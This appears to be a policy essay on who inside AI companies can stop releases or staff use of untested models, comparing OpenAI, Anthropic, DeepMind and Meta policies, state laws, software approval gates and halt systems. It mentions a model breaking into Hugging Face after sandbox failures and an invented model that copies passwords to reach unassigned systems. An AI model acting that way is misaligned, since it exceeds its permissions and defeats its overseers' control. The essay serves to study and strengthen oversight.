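The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the framework's thresholds. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

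These terms give someone other than the chief executive the power to stop a release. Zico Kolter, who has chaired the committee since it became independent of management in 2024, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the gate works, but it doesn't show how the committee would fare in a serious dispute. OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the delays or their length.

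The committee's independence is also limited. Kolter sits only on the non-profit's board, though he can attend the company's board meetings. According to Not For Private Gain, every other non-profit director was also a director of the company as of September 2026. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a promise that within a year at least two directors, including Kolter, would serve only the non-profit. With less than two months left, OpenAI had not named the second director.

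The campaign group found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own. Part-time directors without staff have to learn about problems from the people they oversee. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

The arrangement is least clear about staff use. The *Preparedness Framework* covers agents used only inside OpenAI if they are a substantial advance in capability. A model rated High for hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but the framework doesn't specify how many users count as large-scale. The rules OpenAI described in November 2026 are firmer. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass tests of its behaviour, and of how easily people can monitor it, before it leaves the sandbox. The Safety Advisory Group may examine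 that decision but isn't required to.

The committee's approval right might cover staff use, because its remit includes model development. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right, so outsiders can't tell.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly responsible for deciding a model's risk level and safeguards. These executives could not rewrite a limit by themselves, because Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors and has no financial stake in the company.

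In October 2024, though, Anthropic had given the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan is hard to fool about what a model can do, which is an advantage in a gatekeeper. But he helped lead the research he was supposed to check, so the appointment weakened the separation of duties.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relied on internal councils to approve the response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 gave the release decision to a leadership team and restricted staff access to riskier models.

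| Developer and policy | Who advises | Who decides | Who approves changes to the policy | Staff use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework and restructuring terms | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee; a board committee can halt a release | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision | Major new agents, and Critical models during development |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the trust | Security rules applied before release |
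| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Safety researchers | Internal councils | No outside approver named | Large-scale use of some highly capable models |
| Meta, February 2025 framework | Reviewers from several disciplines | Leadership team | No outside approver named | Access limited to a core team, or to a few experts at the highest risk level |

Under all four policies, company employees made the first decision. Only OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements gave a defined role to a body outside management.

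### Why it is costly to refuse a leading researcher

In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The next month the *New York Times* reported that a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, had accepted a package from Meta worth about $250 million over four years. These offers were exceptional, but they gave managers more reason to fear losing a leading researcher. Such a researcher can join a rival with a better computing budget and take several colleagues along, whereas a surgeon who leaves a hospital after an argument may need months to find a post and build a new team.

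This gives researchers leverage even if they never threaten to leave. A manager who knows about the offers may approve a risky request to avoid an argument, as one would expect from the experiments on dependence. No public evidence shows a researcher using a rival offer to escape a particular safety check, but any such agreement would probably be unspoken, and neither side would have a reason to record it.

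Some founders have a different kind of leverage because they control the shareholder vote. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't outvote him and directors can't easily keep their seats if he wants them gone. A safety officer who refuses a founder with that much control has nobody above the founder to appeal to.

When safety staff leave, the gatekeepers who replace them know less about past arguments and have had less time to earn the standing they may need to refuse a request. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several people who recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there. The list doesn't show that any of them lost a dispute.

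### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI also reorganized the people who test for catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

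In both accounts, separate people now lead the work on each risk, so the dispute is mostly about whether they still form a team. Specialists may run better tests if they work close to other experts in their field. But an evaluator inside a research group may have a manager who wants the model finished. Reporting to a head of safety reduces that danger, provided she, not the research group, controls the evaluators' pay and promotion.

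### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to do this even if its rivals did not. Its new policy separated the measures it would take whatever its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and committed it to regular public reports on risk. Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

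The argument is serious. If the most careful developers stop and the others don't, the least careful companies will build the most capable models. A promise that a company will probably break under pressure may also be worse than a weaker promise that it keeps.

But a fixed commitment to pause also gave employees something to point to when an executive wanted to continue, so they didn't have to win an argument about what rivals might do. Now executives have more discretion, and they have a strong interest in concluding that a pause would be pointless.

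The timing is awkward too, because Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in the same month. Nothing shows that the model prompted the change, but Anthropic would find it hard to prove that it didn't.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

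| | Internal use | Responsibility | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and regularly send summaries of its assessments to the state | It must describe its governance and follow its own published framework | It may not punish staff who handle critical safety risks for reporting serious dangers, and must give them an anonymous channel |
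| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | No separate protection |
| EU code | Signatories assess risk throughout a model's life, but the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market | They must assign responsibility for managing and overseeing risk, and provide resources | They must tell staff about their whistleblower policy and not retaliate |

All three let the company decide who can refuse a chief scientist, how strong the evidence must be and whether an executive can overrule the refusal. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing and following a framework that gives every decision to its founder.

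The penalties are also small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, a hundredth of the signing bonuses that Altman described. The law may have more effect through publicity, because a company that breaks its own published rules risks lawsuits and awkward questions from customers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the California and EU rules, shows how much room a company has in deciding how to meet them. It covers models released outside the company. It also covers models used internally "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 mentions that risk as one example of the dangers of internal use, so OpenAI's wording seems narrower than the law's. The framework does not clearly cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack.

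Not For Private Gain calls the document a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The document leaves out the promise to halt development at the Critical level, for example, and says that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice. But it is stricter in one respect, because it counts an incident as severe if it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the bar at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. But California can fine the company for breaking promises in the document it filed to comply with the law, so promises that appear only in the *Preparedness Framework* have less legal force.

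Executive leaders, the Safety Advisory Group and several senior officers can propose changes to the governance framework. OpenAI's lawyers run the process, and important changes go to the board committee for oversight. An executive could still rewrite a limit, but OpenAI must publish important changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

### Approvals that software enforces

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization early that morning and had bypassed its review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, set up round-the-clock monitoring and make sure employees could not change the prompt without review.

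The harm was minor compared with a cyberattack, but the incident shows the difference between requiring a review and enforcing one. xAI already required a review, yet evidently somebody could change the prompt without one. A better system blocks any change, whether from a new engineer or the founder, until a second authorized person approves it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by more than one party among the controls on unreleased model weights. For access through an ordinary interface, which is how most staff would use a new model, it lists authorized personnel, regular reviews, rate limits and monitoring, but doesn't mention a second approver. A researcher may therefore need a second person's approval to copy a model's weights but not to let 300 colleagues use the model.

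The same method would work for staff access. Each finished model has a digital fingerprint, and the access system could refuse to serve any model whose fingerprint lacks a signed approval. The system has to refuse unregistered models too, because otherwise a researcher could avoid the gate by not registering one. Two approvers who work for the chief scientist count as one in practice, so at least one needs a different boss.

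Some exceptions will still be reasonable. Each should name the model, the users, the purpose and an expiry date, and the system should withdraw access on that date. A quarterly list of exceptions would let the board committee see patterns that no single request reveals. If a company granted 12 exceptions in three months and nine went to the same researcher's group, the directors would see that the group was becoming exempt in practice.

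Software doesn't remove human pressure. An executive can still order two people to approve a request, and someone has to administer the system. But the executive must then give the order to named people who sign the approval, which makes it much harder to deny than an informal conversation.

### A chief scientist wants the model tonight

Suppose a training run at an AI company finishes on a Thursday evening. The chief scientist wants 300 researchers to start using the new model immediately, because a competitor will launch a product on Monday and he thinks the model could fix a fault that has held up his team for weeks. Nobody has tested the model for hacking ability or unwanted behaviour.

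Under a weak design, the company's policy is that models should pass a safety evaluation before wide internal use. An engineer in the research department controls the access list. When the chief scientist asks him to add the names, he does it within ten minutes, because his promotion depends on the chief scientist and he assumes that someone so senior must have permission.

The head of evaluations notices the new model on Friday morning. She writes to the chief executive, who replies that everyone is already using it and asks her to finish the tests the following week. On Tuesday the tests show that the model copies passwords it finds and uses them to reach systems it was not assigned to. By then the model has spent four days working in the company's real code. The records contain only an access list with 300 new names, with no refusal or override.

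In the stronger design, the access system refuses the same request because the model has no approval. The chief scientist can ask for an exception at any hour, but a safety officer and a security officer on night duty must both agree, and neither works for him. The board committee appoints the safety officers, and only the committee can remove them.

The safety officer has options between admitting all 300 users and admitting none. She allows ten researchers to work on the fault inside a sandbox with no internet access, no real passwords and a monitor running. Their access ends after 48 hours unless she renews it. The system sends the committee the request, the decision and the reasons for each. On Saturday afternoon, the monitor reports that the model has tried a dummy password that the testers planted.

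If the chief scientist thinks she is wrong, he can appeal to the chief executive, who can overrule her only if the chair of the board committee also signs. The company keeps an override for real emergencies, but the two people most eager to launch cannot use it by themselves.

The chief scientist might well understand the model better than the safety officer does, but could still misjudge its risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

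The stronger design can still fail. The safety officer might approve everything, or the directors might ignore the notices. If the chief scientist threatens to resign, the committee may give way. But under this design, several people must fail in their duties and sign their names before the untested model reaches 300 desks.

### Stopping a model that is already running

A gate at the start can't catch everything, so a developer also needs a way to stop work that has begun. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output. The system can stop the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 adds that the halt happens in the shared computing system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

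These features address the technical failure of September 2026, when an automatic shutdown did not work. They do less about the human failure of 27 June, when on-call staff advised against stopping a test, because a faster switch makes no difference if nobody wants to use it.

OpenAI's other change is more useful here. Since August, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like a safety case, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The rule would be stronger if any one of the three teams could order the pause and all three had to agree before work resumed. Otherwise, a respected researcher might talk the others into calling an alert false.

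### Outside assessors and protected reports

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had begun letting four outside organizations work inside the company. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to evaluate its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees and a way to resolve disputes.

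Talking to staff matters because favouritism leaves few written traces. An assessor who read only test results would have seen nothing wrong in the weak design on Thursday night, but could have learned a great deal in five minutes by asking the engineer why he had added 300 names. The assessors would be more useful if they could also read the log of exceptions and take concerns straight to the board committee.

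The protocols also include rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. These matter in this job market because an assessor who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient. However, OpenAI still invited the assessors and agreed on terms with them, and it describes their role as evaluation without mentioning any power to stop a model. They are closer to Barings' auditors than to a risk officer who can refuse a trade, so someone inside the company needs the authority to act on their findings.

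Employees can provide information that assessors miss. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says the company expects staff to report possible misconduct, such as bypassing access controls. The *Preparedness Framework* also lets employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. In principle, an engineer who doubts an executive's claim that a model has passed can check it without accusing anyone.

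Reporting works better when the gate is technical. In the weak design, the engineer used access rights he really had, so a colleague who saw the new names might not have recognized a violation. If the system requires two signatures, getting around them is obviously a violation.

SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. The engineer with the access list might not qualify, although California's general law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a crime or a breach of regulations. A developer could extend the same protection to everyone who can see or change who has access to a model. Reports should go directly to the board committee, since a safety officer can't easily investigate the executive who sets her budget.

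### The price of stronger gates

Delaying researchers' access to new models slows their work. Suppose that a company has 1,000 researchers, that each new model makes them 5 per cent more productive than the last, and that a safety review takes three working days. With each review, the company then loses the equivalent of 150 days of one researcher's work. With 20 new models a year, it loses 3,000 days, or a year's work by about 12 full-time researchers. That loss is noticeable but modest for a company of this size. It would be much greater if reviews regularly took a month, or if the researchers had no older model to use in the meantime.

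Axios reports that Helen Toner thinks developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. That is a reason to judge a gate by whether its tests are finished, and to publish a target for how long they should take. A target also protects researchers from a gatekeeper who avoids blame by never deciding.

Strict gates can also hide problems that appear only when people use a model. OpenAI discovered the new failures of its long-running model through limited use by staff, and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A rule that kept every model from every employee until it passed all tests would have prevented that discovery, or postponed it until after release. The sandbox exception in the invented example lets a few closely watched users find new failures where the model can do little damage.

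Some research doesn't fit a gate built for finished products. A laboratory may save hundreds of versions of a model in a month, most barely different from the last. If each needed two signatures, the safety officers would soon sign without reading, much as surgical teams can tick a checklist without pausing. A company could let researchers use a version without signatures if it is no more capable than a model already approved and runs in the same setting with the same permissions. Someone outside the research group would have to define "no more capable" and check a random sample of these versions, or researchers would stretch the category to include whatever was urgent.

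The loss of talent is the hardest effect to estimate. A few researchers might leave for a company with weaker rules, and one exceptional person could matter more than the 12 full-time researchers in the calculation above. Weak rules can also drive people away, and nobody has published figures showing whether strict or weak rules drive away more. Predictable rules probably cause less resentment than a personal refusal, because a researcher who waits three days like everyone else has not lost an argument with the safety officer.

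A legal minimum would reduce the threat further, because a researcher could not escape the rules by joining a competitor in the same country. It would also weaken the argument that a company gains nothing by being careful alone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't yet set such a minimum, since each developer writes its own framework. A law could require independent sign-off before staff use a model while letting companies choose the tests, since they know their own models much better than legislators do.
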